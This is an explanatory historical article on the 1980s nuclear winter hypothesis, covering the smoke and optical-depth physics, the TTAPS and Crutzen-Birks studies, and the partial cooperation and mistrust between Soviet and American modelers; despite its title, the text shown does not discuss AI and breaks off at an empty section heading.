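# Joint Soviet and Western scientific assessments of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and what they suggest for AI risk

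## What nuclear winter is and how the idea arose

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that smoke would cause if nuclear explosions set cities and forests on fire. Nobody has observed one, so the idea rests on calculations. Atmospheric scientists published the first of these in 1982 and 1983, for a large war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* credits the name to Richard Turco of the California firm R&D Associates, who worked on the 1983 study.

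Scientific American's *The Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* describes the earlier view that the countries that fought a nuclear war would probably collapse, while most countries that stayed out, and so most of humanity, would survive. The nuclear winter hypothesis held that smoke from the war could threaten those other countries too. This claim started a fierce argument among scientists and policymakers which, according to Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), lasted for the rest of the decade. Between 1982 and 1988, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and about thirty other countries reviewed the evidence, partly together. Their work is one of the few precedents for rival states jointly examining a shared danger, and so for any attempt to do the same with advanced AI.

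### From warheads to lost harvests

The chain of causes begins with heat from the nuclear fireball, which ignites whatever will burn within its range. The blast then starts more fires. Cities would burn even in a war that did not target them, because many military targets lie in or beside them, as the *Executive Summary* of the largest 1980s assessment of the subject points out. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body, ran that assessment. One of its chapters, *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), explains that the early studies counted an area as burned if it received at least 20 calories of heat per square centimetre. This rule gives roughly 250 square kilometres of fire for each megaton (Mt), the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT. It probably undercounts, because Hiroshima burned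 out to where the heat had fallen to about 7 calories per square centimetre.

What burns matters as much as how much burns. In an open flame, heat strips hydrogen out of organic molecules, and the remaining carbon condenses into tiny black spheres that clump into chains. This soot, or elemental carbon, absorbs sunlight very well. Smoldering fires make almost none of it, and their pale smoke mostly scatters light. The amount of soot also varies greatly with the fuel. In one set of estimates that Pittock and colleagues review, construction wood turns 1.5% of its mass into smoke, a third of it carbon, while oil and asphalt turn 7% into smoke, 70% of it carbon. By these estimates, burning a tonne of oil yields about ten times as much soot as burning a tonne of wood.

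The smoke then rises, and the hotter the fire, the higher it goes. Levi and Rothman's 1985 review for physicists, *Nuclear winter*, gives typical heights of 1 to 5 kilometres for forest fires and 1 to 7 for city fires. A firestorm, in which a whole district burns as a single fire, can send smoke higher. The plume over Hamburg in the Second World War reached an estimated 13 kilometres. How long the smoke lasts depends largely on its height. According to Pittock and colleagues, particles of the relevant size normally last a few days to a week in the lower troposphere (the troposphere is the layer that holds the weather), about a month near its top, and one to two years in the lower stratosphere above it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that researchers still care so much about smoke reaching the stratosphere because it lasts longer and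 spreads farther there.

Black smoke can also rise after it enters the air, because the sunlight it absorbs warms the air around it. Levi and Rothman describe a simulation in which 170 million tonnes of smoke entered the air between 2 and 5 kilometres up in July. After twenty days, ten times as much smoke was still in the air as in a run where the smoke absorbed no light.

Scavenging, the removal of smoke by cloud droplets, rain and snow, would counteract all this, but nobody knew how effective it would be. Fresh soot repels water. Rain also doesn't easily catch particles between about 0.1 and 1 micrometre in radius, which are too large to diffuse into the drops and too small to collide with them. These are the particles that dim sunlight most effectively. The early studies assumed that rain clouds over the fires would immediately wash out 30 to 50% of the smoke, and SCOPE lists that assumption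 as a major uncertainty in every assessment of the time.

Smoke high in the air cools the ground even as the smoke itself heats up, because soot blocks visible light far better than infrared. Ordinarily, sunlight passes through the air and warms the surface, which sends the energy back as infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases slow its escape. A high layer of soot keeps the sun's energy from reaching the ground but does little to hold in the ground's own heat. Levi and Rothman call this an inverse greenhouse effect and illustrate it with a deliberately crude model of the Earth's energy balance. Without smoke, the model's surface is at 303 kelvin (30 °C). An opaque smoke layer above the greenhouse gases lowers it to 234 kelvin (−39 °C), while the same layer below them lowers it only to 282 kelvin (9 °C). These temperatures are not forecasts, but they show that the cooling depends heavily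 on the smoke's height.

The last link is food, which even slight cooling can threaten. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was probably the best-known scientist in America at the time. His essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, describes the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which cooled the globe by only about 1 °C but gave Europe and America a "year without a summer". Sagan estimated that one degree of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. A fall of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out wheat and corn in the United States, even if every farm and tractor survived. Cities held about a week's supply of food. Japan imported three-quarters of its food, so people there could starve even if the country had no bombing or frost.

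Nuclear winter would require a great many cities to burn at once. Sagan used this point to explain why wartime city fires and hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had not frozen the world. The tests were spread over many years and took place over desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set little alight. The wartime fires were few by comparison and spread over many months, so their smoke never built up.

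### Optical depth and a worked example

How dark it would get depends on optical depth, a measure of how much a layer of air dims a beam of light. If the optical depth is τ, the fraction of the beam that gets through is e to the power −τ, where e is about 2.718. An optical depth of 1 lets 37% through, 2 lets through 14%, and 3 lets through 5%.

Particles dim a beam of light by absorbing and scattering it. Absorption turns the light into heat. Scattering changes its direction, often only slightly, so much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Extinction is the sum of absorption and scattering. Absorption matters most for the climate, and the elemental carbon causes most of it.

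To find the optical depth one needs the mass of carbon above each square metre and the absorption per gram. Laboratory measurements of soot, Pittock and colleagues report, consistently fall between 8 and 10 square metres per gram, and they adopt 10. (The figure is for carbon alone. Levi and Rothman give 2 to 5 for smoke as a whole, which contains a lot besides carbon.) Now take 30 million tonnes of elemental carbon, the amount left after early scavenging in two of the main studies, and spread it evenly between latitudes 30 and 70 degrees north, the belt that holds most of the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union:

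- Mass per area: 3 × 10¹³ grams ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 0.27 grams per square metre.
- Optical depth: 0.27 × 10 ≈ 2.7.
- Light let through: e to the power −2.7 ≈ 0.07, or about 7%.

A quarter of a gram of soot over each square metre blocks 93% of direct sunlight. Pittock and colleagues make the same calculation for a slightly larger area, half the Northern Hemisphere, and get 0.23 grams per square metre and an optical depth of 2.3, which blocks a little over 90%.

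That figure is for the sun directly overhead. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its rays pass through twice as much smoke, so the optical depth doubles to 5.4 and less than 1% of the light gets through. Scattering reduces the light somewhat further by lengthening its path through the smoke. With an approximate correction for scattering, Pittock and colleagues estimate about 1% of normal sunlight over a quarter of the planet. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the darkness, since smoke would take time to spread that far and some of it would fall out on the way.

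Because the relation is exponential, an error in the estimated amount of smoke does not produce a proportional error in the amount of light reaching the ground. Halving the carbon in the example lets through 26% of the light instead of 7%, nearly four times as much. Doubling it reduces the figure to under half a percent, though by then the ground is so dark that the difference hardly matters. Much of the later dispute over nuclear winter was about where on this curve a real war would fall.

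### How Crutzen and Birks came upon smoke

In the 1970s, the main worry about nuclear war's effect on the atmosphere was ozone loss. Large nuclear fireballs make nitrogen oxides, and if these reach the stratosphere they destroy the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000 Mt war could halve the ozone layer over much of the Earth. It judged from past volcanic eruptions that dust would have little effect on the climate, but it did not work through the effects of smoke. A few reports from the mid-1960s had mentioned smoke in passing, according to Levi and Rothman, but nobody had quantified it.

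In 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences devoted an issue of its journal, *Ambio*, to the aftermath of nuclear war. It asked two atmospheric chemists to review the effects on the atmosphere. They were Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, and John Birks of the University of Colorado. According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, they were reworking the ozone chemistry when they realized that the fires might matter more. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, adds that Crutzen was uneasy about the 1975 study because it had focused on dust and not fully accounted for smoke and smog.

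Crutzen and Birks's article, *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*, reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch's *Paul J. Crutzen* (2016), shows how the question shifted from ozone to smoke. The editors of Ambio had supplied a scenario for a war of 5,750 Mt in which few weapons were larger than a megaton. Smaller fireballs do not rise as high, so very little nitrogen oxide would get above 15 kilometres, and the ozone layer, which Crutzen and Birks had been asked about, would largely escape direct damage. But nitrogen oxides lower down form smog when they mix with gases from burning vegetation. To work out how much smog there would be, Crutzen and Birks had to estimate the fires, which led them to consider the smoke.

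They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, an area about the size of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. That much forest holds about 22 billion tonnes of dry matter. If a quarter of it burned, and each tonne gave off 75 kilograms of particles, the fires would produce about 400 million tonnes of smoke. As a check, they scaled up the smoke from ordinary American forest fires and got 200 million tonnes. They concluded that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. Smoke from forest fires in western Canada had already halved the sunlight in Washington, DC, in September 1950.

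The forest estimate now looks too high. Levi and Rothman cite a detailed study that found that a 4,100 Mt attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, even in the worst season. Crutzen and Birks had also pointed to smoke from burning cities and oil, though they did not calculate how much there would be, and this turned out to be the stronger argument.

### The TTAPS study

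The next step grew out of work by Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon on how dust storms change the temperature of Mars. According to Sagan (1983), Pollack and Toon, both at NASA's Ames Research Center, were keen to try the method on the Earth. They calculated how much large volcanic eruptions should cool the globe, and the answers, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. With Turco and Thomas Ackerman, they were reassessing the 1975 findings when they heard of Crutzen and Birks's work and added smoke to their calculations. The study is known as TTAPS, after the initials of the five researchers. A draft circulated in the spring of 1983, almost a hundred scientists reviewed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April, and the journal Science published the paper on 23 December.

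*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) linked three models in sequence. The first, a war scenario, gave the number, size and targets of the explosions. The second followed the smoke and dust particles as they clumped together and fell out. The third calculated how light and heat would move through the altered air, and from that the temperature at the ground. This third model was one-dimensional, meaning that it represented the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column with average properties. It had no winds, no seasons and no day and night. Smoke could move up and down in the column but not sideways, so the team had to assume that it spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere at once.

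The column also stood on land, with no ocean nearby to release heat. The team knew this exaggerated the cold, and estimated from separate runs that the ocean would reduce the temperature drop by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. The model ran quickly enough to simulate dozens of wars, but it could not show where the smoke would go. General circulation models could in principle do that, because they calculate winds, temperature and rain over the whole globe in three dimensions. Groups in Colorado, California and Moscow soon applied theirs to the problem.

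Three of the cases dominated the later discussion. Sagan lists their yields and targets, and the smoke figures come from Levi and Rothman.

| | Baseline war | Counterforce war | City attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 5,000 Mt | 3,000 Mt | 100 Mt |
| Explosions | 10,400 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Share of yield on urban or industrial targets | 20% | none | 100% |
| Smoke | about 225 million tonnes | none, by assumption | about 60% of the baseline |

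In the baseline war, 240,000 square kilometres of city and 500,000 of forest burn. Most of the urban smoke comes from the suburbs. City centres hold far more fuel per square metre, but they cover only about 5% of the urban area, and the team expected firestorms there to burn more cleanly and rain out half their soot. The temperature over land falls by about 30 °C within three weeks and is still below normal a year later. The abstract of the TTAPS paper, *Nuclear winter*, gives land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C and daylight at a few percent of normal for many wars of several thousand megatons.

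The counterforce scenario, an attack only on missile silos and other military sites, was meant to be optimistic. It assumes that nothing catches fire, "not a blade of grass" in Sagan's phrase, so only dust from ground-level explosions dims the sun. Even so, Sagan put the temporary cooling at roughly 10 °C. Levi and Rothman report a maximum of 7 °C for a model run with dust and no smoke. Dust causes milder cooling than smoke, but the cooling fades slowly because large fireballs carry the dust into the stratosphere.

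The 100 Mt attack got the most attention. It used a fiftieth of the baseline's explosive power, less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenal at the time, but the cooling was about as sharp. The paper projected land temperatures below freezing for months, even in summer. Sagan wrote of a "very rough threshold" at a few hundred explosions over cities, a phrase that came up in arguments about strategy for years afterward.

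Levi and Rothman found that this case differed from the baseline in more than size. All thousand warheads fall on the dense centres of cities. By their account, the team had also doubled the fuel available there and the share of each city that counts as centre, and had more than doubled the fraction of fuel that ends up as lasting smoke. Together these changes give nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have given for the same fires. Sagan's own table, however, leaves the fuel per square metre unchanged. Pittock and colleagues later judged that burning a hundred large urban centres completely could, within the uncertainties, produce about as much smoke as the baseline war, so the case was extreme but not absurd. It does show that megatons are a poor measure of the danger, because the climate responds to soot, and the amount of soot depends on how many city centres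 and oil stores burn.

The amount of soot was the weakest part of the calculation. It is the product of four factors: the area burned, the fuel burned per square metre, the fraction of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the fraction of the smoke that escapes early rain. None was well known. Estimates of how much fuel becomes smoke came from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns, because nobody had measured the smoke from a burning city. When Levi and Rothman combined what they considered reasonable ranges for each factor, the total ran from 4 to 318 million tonnes. The TTAPS baseline is toward the top of that range. At the bottom there would be no nuclear winter, and they noted that a thin, low layer of smoke might even warm the ground slightly. A better climate model could not reduce this uncertainty, because the amount of smoke is an input to the model.

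### The autumn of 1983

The findings came out at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced a program to build defenses against its missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. When the first of a new group of American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. By Sagan's count, the two countries together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons, with a combined yield near 15,000 Mt.

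Before Science printed the paper, Sagan and his colleagues announced the results at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, and Sagan wrote a popular account for Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. American troops had invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada the week before. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes a theory that the invasion helped nuclear winter get press coverage, because reporters who had faced restrictions on covering the invasion came home short of news.

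## How Soviet and American modelers came to work together

The Moscow group could run a general circulation model of nuclear war's effects on climate within months of hearing about the problem because its leader, Vladimir Aleksandrov, had learned climate modeling in Colorado. Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had made three research visits to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder and brought American model code home. Other channels for scientific contact opened between 1981 and 1985. Scientists used a few to share computer code and calculations, but many produced little beyond speeches.

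Much of the detailed record comes from Americans who distrusted the exchange. In the CIA's secret assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), three intelligence services tried to judge how far Moscow was using the subject for propaganda. Leon Goure, an analyst at a defense contractor, took up the same question for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) and *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986). These documents are useful for dates, names and who asked for what. Their judgments of Soviet motives need more caution, and the CIA assessment states that nobody in Washington knew what Soviet leaders privately believed.

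### Aleksandrov in Colorado

The exchange began long before scientists worried about nuclear winter. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed scientific exchange agreements that covered climate research, and Aleksandrov travelled under them. According to the CIA, Soviet interest in fast American computers led to his move into the field. In 1976 his superiors told him to switch from gas dynamics and plasma physics to climatology. Two years later they sent him to the United States to study general circulation models and write a version that would run on slower Soviet machines. He returned in 1980 and 1982. While there, he requested and received time on NCAR's Cray-1, one of the fastest computers in the world.

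In a 1983 paper, Aleksandrov noted that simulating a single year with his simplified model took 40 hours on the Computing Center's BESM-6 and would take about eight minutes on a Cray-1. The Cray-1 was therefore about 300 times faster for this work. Modelers have to repeat a run many times to see how the result changes with the season or the amount of smoke, which would take weeks on the BESM-6 and a morning on the Cray-1.

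He also came back with two versions of an American general circulation model. The Soviet weather and climate service, usually called Hydromet, had been unable to get one. Hydromet employed the country's experienced climate researchers and was the obvious place for such a study, but the Computing Center had the working model, so the research went there. Aleksandrov told Goure in August 1983 that he had reluctantly taken charge of the Center's climate laboratory a year earlier, and that his team consisted of about 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist". They could calculate how smoke would change the winds and temperatures, but they were poorly placed to estimate how much smoke there would be.

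### Moiseyev, Velikhov and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

Alexander Tarko recalls in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter* that Nikita Moiseyev, the deputy director of the Computing Center, set up two divisions there in the late 1970s, one to model the global climate and the other to model the biosphere. Aleksandrov built the climate model, and Tarko built a model of how carbon dioxide moves through plants, soil and sea, region by region. The original purpose was to study problems such as greenhouse warming, but when nuclear winter came up, the Center could use the models to calculate a change in temperature and then estimate its effect on forests and crops. According to Tarko, no other institute in the country had models that could do this.

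Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, was senior enough to put the Center to work, as a vice president of the Academy of Sciences and director of the Soviet effort to build supercomputers. He also knew American scientists. Frank von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that Velikhov often visited Princeton's plasma physics laboratory and wore a Princeton tie to welcome him to Moscow. From 1981 Velikhov chaired the Soviet side of regular arms control talks between the two countries' academies of sciences. In its assessment, the CIA supposed that he heard of nuclear winter at one of the many conferences he attended, and thought that studying it would teach Soviet scientists about computing and might turn foreign opinion against the arms race.

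Reagan's missile defense speech of 23 March 1983 prompted Velikhov to organise an appeal against the plan, which more than 200 members of the Academy signed. It then led to a meeting in Moscow on 17–19 May, where over 500 Soviet scientists and about 50 foreign guests founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat, with Velikhov as chairman. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute; Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a popular weekly science program on television; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian.

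Accounts of the committee differ sharply. Goure stresses the speech that Boris Ponomarev, a senior Communist Party official, gave to the founding conference. Ponomarev told the scientists that their duty was to show the grave consequences of nuclear war, to rebut talk of a "limited" one and to expose the opponents of disarmament. Von Hippel then chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a group that had campaigned against the arms race since 1945. He describes a letter that the committee sent the federation a few months after the speech. The committee wrote that American physicists had persuaded their Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defenses were futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. They had not, and an invitation to Moscow followed. Both accounts can be right, because the party wanted the committee for its peace campaign, and the physicists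 who ran it also had real technical questions for the Americans.

Climate hardly came up at the May conference. The only paper on it was by Georgy Golitsyn, an atmospheric physicist who had studied dust storms on Mars, and his institute's director, Alexander Obukhov. Golitsyn said that estimating the total effect of a nuclear war would require numerical models of the atmosphere's circulation that allowed for the smoke and the altered chemistry. "Such models do not exist in the world today," he added. Aleksandrov, who did not speak at the conference, had such a model ready by August.

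### Cambridge and Erice, 1983

Aleksandrov found his war scenario in April, at the Cambridge review of the TTAPS draft. Goure writes that he was the only Soviet scientist there, while the CIA's list of meetings names Golitsyn. Aleksandrov certainly attended, because he later said that the meeting had inspired his work and that his smoke figures came from Sagan's group. Tarko describes something closer to a joint plan, in which the climate scientists at a meeting early that year agreed on how much smoke to assume, how high it would rise and how large the particles would be. Using the same inputs is a sensible way to compare climate models, since any difference in the results must then come from the models, but it means the results cannot serve as separate evidence about the smoke.

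The Soviet calculation was finished, written up and printed in English within four months. The CIA considered this extraordinary because such work normally took years in the Soviet Union, where computers were slow and even computer paper was scarce. The CIA's assessment credits Velikhov with finding the resources.

Aleksandrov presented the results at Erice, a hill town in Sicily where the Italian physicist Antonino Zichichi ran an annual International Seminar on Nuclear War. At the same session, held on 19–24 August, Zichichi, Velikhov and Edward Teller signed an agreement that Soviet and American scientists would share updated assessments of nuclear winter and work together to simulate and evaluate the global consequences of a war between their countries. Teller was an unlikely signatory. He had been a leading figure in creating the hydrogen bomb, he was promoting nuclear-powered lasers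 for missile defense, and that autumn he called the nuclear winter forecasts "premature". But his laboratory at Livermore, California, had climate modelers and fast computers, and he and Velikhov could compare calculations of the danger without agreeing about it.

The agreement was among scientists and did not commit either government to release anything. Goure, who was also at Erice, privately asked Velikhov why the Soviet side was not providing its own data. Velikhov replied, "We use your data, we just interpret it our way."

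In September Aleksandrov spoke at a symposium on humanity and the biosphere in Helsinki. Tarko remembers it as the first public talk on the Soviet results, though the Erice session came a month earlier. Beforehand, Aleksandrov showed Moiseyev a graph of the falling temperature, which shocked him. After the talk, an elderly Finnish philosopher told Tarko that he had been through the whole war and had never been so scared.

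### Washington by satellite

Sagan's group announced its findings at a conference on 31 October and 1 November 1983, which also introduced the Soviet modelers to a large Western audience. Aleksandrov and Golitsyn both had papers on the program. Time reported that about 600 scientists and environmentalists attended and that four Soviet scientists addressed them by satellite from Moscow. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the video link lasted 90 minutes and that the Soviet participants were "much taken" with it.

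The participants mostly agreed. Yuri Izrael, the head of Hydromet, estimated that about 1% of the finest particles would reach the stratosphere, and he warned that ozone, carbon dioxide and other gases from the fires might warm the climate after the initial cooling. Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, argued that nitrogen dioxide from nuclear tests had already cooled the Earth by perhaps half a degree. Goure dismisses these technical points as side issues. They came from Soviet work, but they had little to do with the amount of soot, on which the forecast mainly depended.

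Sagan then asked the Soviet scientists for the sizes of the particles in debris from their nuclear tests before 1963, when the two countries stopped testing in the atmosphere. He also asked whether they had particle sizes and absorption figures for smoke from large fires in the Soviet Union, and whether they would eventually describe the nuclear wars they considered likely. By one published account, a tense pause followed. Izrael finally said that the dialogue should continue and that he had questions for the Americans as well. Sagdeev was more forthcoming, suggesting that test data might be useful in joint work on the models, along with Soviet observations of volcanoes and solar flares. Velikhov, who closed for the Soviet side, did not mention the requests.

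Personal contacts still grew quickly. A delegation from the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow in late November and asked Velikhov to speak at a forum that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield were holding in Washington. He at first said he could not, but then came on 18 days' notice with Aleksandrov, Kapitsa and a physician. The federation hosted them in Washington, Princeton and Boston before and after the forum to discuss arms control, fusion, meteorology, medicine and further exchanges. At the forum on 8 December, Velikhov said that 100 Mt could cause a nuclear winter, while Kapitsa put the threshold at 500 to 1,000 Mt. The Soviet newspaper Izvestiya reported that the two countries' scientists held identical opinions.

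In January 1984 Aleksandrov spoke at the Vatican, where he met Pope John Paul II. The CIA lists 21 gatherings between April 1983 and November 1984 at which Soviet scientists discussed nuclear winter. At some of these, foreign guests arrived to find that the Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report.

### Moscow, August 1984

The Erice agreement led to one proper working meeting, which Moiseyev hosted at the Computing Center on 13–17 August 1984. Five Americans attended: Joseph Knox, Frederick Luther, Michael MacCracken and Joyce Penner from Livermore, and William Parker, a fire researcher at the National Bureau of Standards. They met 27 Soviet scientists from the Center, other Academy institutes and Hydromet. Goure's second report contains the fullest available account.

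The program began with large fires, the subject on which the Americans most needed Soviet help. Two papers were scheduled, one on the movement of air in big fires and one on the theory of mass fires, but neither speaker appeared. Moiseyev instead explained that the Center had held seminars on mass fires and concluded that they involved too many linked processes to model, so it had put off the research and any experiments.

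The hosts had more to offer on the climate itself. Georgy Stenchikov, Aleksandrov's co-author, presented new runs in which winds carried the smoke. Earlier simulations had kept it fixed, and in this respect the Soviet work was ahead of comparable American models. Golitsyn and colleagues calculated that smoke with an optical depth of 3, starting in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, would take about 13 days to fill the normal depth of the troposphere. But they assumed the smoke covered the whole hemisphere at once and left out its early removal by cloud and rain, as TTAPS had.

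Moiseyev told the visitors that the main question was settled and that it was time to move on to other problems. He said the Center had done calculations with Sagan and with Stephen Schneider of NCAR, and considered the simulations essentially right. Kapitsa asked how and when they should take the message to the peoples of the world.

Mikhail Budyko, one of the senior climatologists in the Soviet Union, disagreed. He said that the projections could not yet count as final. Small differences in how models represent a process can produce large differences in what they predict, and he thought there had been too much duplication in nuclear winter research. He wanted checks that did not depend on the same kind of model, and suggested looking at how temperature responds to the seasons, the climate record of the past hundred years, and the mass extinctions of the distant past. His criticism applied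 to his hosts as much as to the Americans, since the Computing Center had borrowed its method and its assumptions about smoke from American work.

Kondratyev also thought that observations could test parts of the theory. Volcanic eruptions, for instance, show how a plume spreads. But his own work shows how hard it can be to forecast from observations. He now estimated that the nuclear tests of the late 1950s and early 1960s had cooled the Northern Hemisphere by 0.3 °C, and from this he predicted a fall of 10 °C after a 10,000 Mt war, even without smoke. That forecast multiplies a barely detectable signal, and any error in it, by more than thirty. He was more convincing on ozone. Turco and colleagues had estimated that a meteorite that exploded over Siberia in 1908 destroyed 30% of the ozone layer; Kondratyev's group put the loss at 5%. He also reported that pollution seldom rises above the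 natural cloud layer, which suggested that clouds are good at removing it. Although the official position at the meeting was that the question of nuclear winter was settled, his finding pointed toward a milder one.

Goure concludes that the meeting revealed more disagreement than agreement. That is a reasonable result for a technical meeting, because the Americans learned in five days that Soviet experts were divided, which they could not have learned from Soviet publications.

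### Boston, January 1985

The Soviet delegation had changed by the next meeting, held in Boston on 28–30 January 1985. Its members came from Hydromet, its Main Geophysical Observatory and two institutes of the Academy, and Goure's list includes nobody from the Computing Center. A month earlier, the CIA assessment had predicted a change like this. Izrael ran the Soviet side of the environmental exchanges with the United States, and he could use that position to bring in his own, more experienced climate scientists or to keep Aleksandrov's group out. Research money and election to the Academy were at stake.

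The visitors said candidly that they did not know who would run Soviet nuclear winter research, and that it was stalled because Velikhov had not provided new funds. Field experiments with fires were on hold, though some laboratory work might go ahead. Golitsyn's institute was making a modest effort to measure how smoke-like particles absorb light and how easily rain removes them.

A Soviet scientist said that military representatives at one of the institutes wanted someone to model smaller nuclear wars, to see whether the effects might be only regional. In public, Soviet spokesmen insisted that any use of nuclear weapons was likely to end in a global nuclear winter.

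### What the Americans asked for and did not get

Between 1983 and 1985 American scientists made four main requests, and none of them was met in full.

| Request | Why it mattered | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Particle sizes in debris from Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests | Size determines how long dust stays up and how well it blocks light | Sagdeev's suggestion that the data might help joint work, then nothing |
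| Particle sizes and light absorption of smoke from large Soviet fires | Smoke was the least certain input to every model | A report of soot at 5 to 6 kilometres over a Siberian fire in 1984, without optical measurements |
| Nuclear wars that Soviet scientists considered likely | The targets determine how much burns | No scenarios, but advice to model wars of around 20,000 Mt |
| Soviet and American climate models run on the same inputs | It would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the assumed smoke | No agreement to do it |

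Richard Turco of the TTAPS team went to an international workshop in Leningrad in May 1984 hoping for fire data, but said he got a "rehash" of Aleksandrov's earlier work. In March 1985 the US Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) that Soviet scientists had repeatedly ignored the requests and that the flow of useful technical work was "almost all one-way".

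Secrecy probably explains the missing test data, but it is unclear how much the data would have helped. Weinberger admits that most American tests were done on the wrong kind of ground or without the right measurements, which left the mass of fine dust uncertain by a factor of ten. Soviet records might have filled that gap, or they might have been just as incomplete.

The lack of scenarios is harder to explain by secrecy alone, because scientists and editors invented the wars in the Western studies, and a Soviet scientist could have done the same without seeing a war plan. Goure explains that this was difficult because official doctrine held that no nuclear war could stay limited, and there was no public discussion in the Soviet Union of which cities might burn, there or in America. Anyone who published a range of possible wars would have contradicted the doctrine and broken the rule against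 discussing targets publicly.

The Soviet press openly reported huge fires in the 1970s, including 275 that burned at almost the same time around the Siberian city of Chita in 1976. An older case might have been even more useful. In the summer of 1915, smoke from forest and peat fires covered 6.8 million square kilometres of Siberia. Sunlight there fell by 35% that August and harvests suffered, but according to Goure average temperatures do not seem to have changed appreciably. He found no sign that Moiseyev's group had tried to analyse the 1915 fires. In October 1984 Moiseyev told a meeting in Paris that large experimental fires cost too much, that a plot of forest 100 metres square was the likely limit, and that accidental fires were hard to interpret. He also announced that the Center was nevertheless working on a model of big fires. Lack of money and equipment explains much of this, but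 not why the group neglected old records.

The fourth request was the easiest to grant. The Computing Center already had a working model, descended from an American one, and running it on a shared set of inputs would have taken some machine time and revealed no secrets. The CIA assessment attributes the refusal to politics: Moscow wanted its research to look independent and original, and a close comparison might have obliged Soviet scientists to accept a milder result. The assessment gives the same reason for why higher political authorities apparently vetoed joint experiments that Soviet scientists had at first wanted. This explanation is an inference by an adversary's intelligence services, and the assessment does not identify who turned the comparison down, but neither secrecy nor the computing time required explains the refusal better.

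### The worry about technology transfer

American officials also asked what knowledge and software Soviet visitors were taking home. The CIA assessment notes that Aleksandrov had used Cray computers, had become skilled at adapting complex models to different machines, and had acquired climate models that could help Soviet science and agriculture. It adds that Soviet intelligence "could conceivably" gain from the contacts. Weinberger told Congress that nuclear winter research gave the Soviet Union some additional access to American specialists in supercomputers and modeling software.

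Soviet modelers did gain skill, but their hardware limited what they could do with it. The atmospheric part of the Computing Center's model followed a design that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had documented in 1971, and Western modelers considered it obsolete. The Center had hoped to run a more advanced model on a newer computer, the YeS-1060, but could not get the computer to work properly. Even when it worked, the YeS-1060 managed only about 0.3 million operations a second on precise scientific problems, compared with some 20 million for a typical Western climate run. Judging by the intelligence services' own figures, the Soviet Union seems to have learned a method it could not yet fully use. The figures include no example of military benefit.

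The United States got less than it asked for, but more than Weinberger implied when he spoke of one-way traffic. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov produced the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter. Their model let the ocean cool, while the first American three-dimensional models held its temperature fixed, and a year later it included moving smoke. Their inputs had serious errors, but American modelers could still see which features were worth adding. Through the meetings, American scientists, and through them the government, also learned what they otherwise couldn't about the unfunded Soviet programs, the rivalry between institutes, Budyko's doubts and the Soviet military's interest in smaller wars. Much of what the CIA and Goure knew came from scientists who had attended.

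The trust between the physicists' committees also helped on other subjects. In 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel helped arrange for an American environmental group to set up seismic stations beside the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to its pause in testing. A few years earlier, Soviet scientists had not released even old data on test debris.

### Aleksandrov's disappearance

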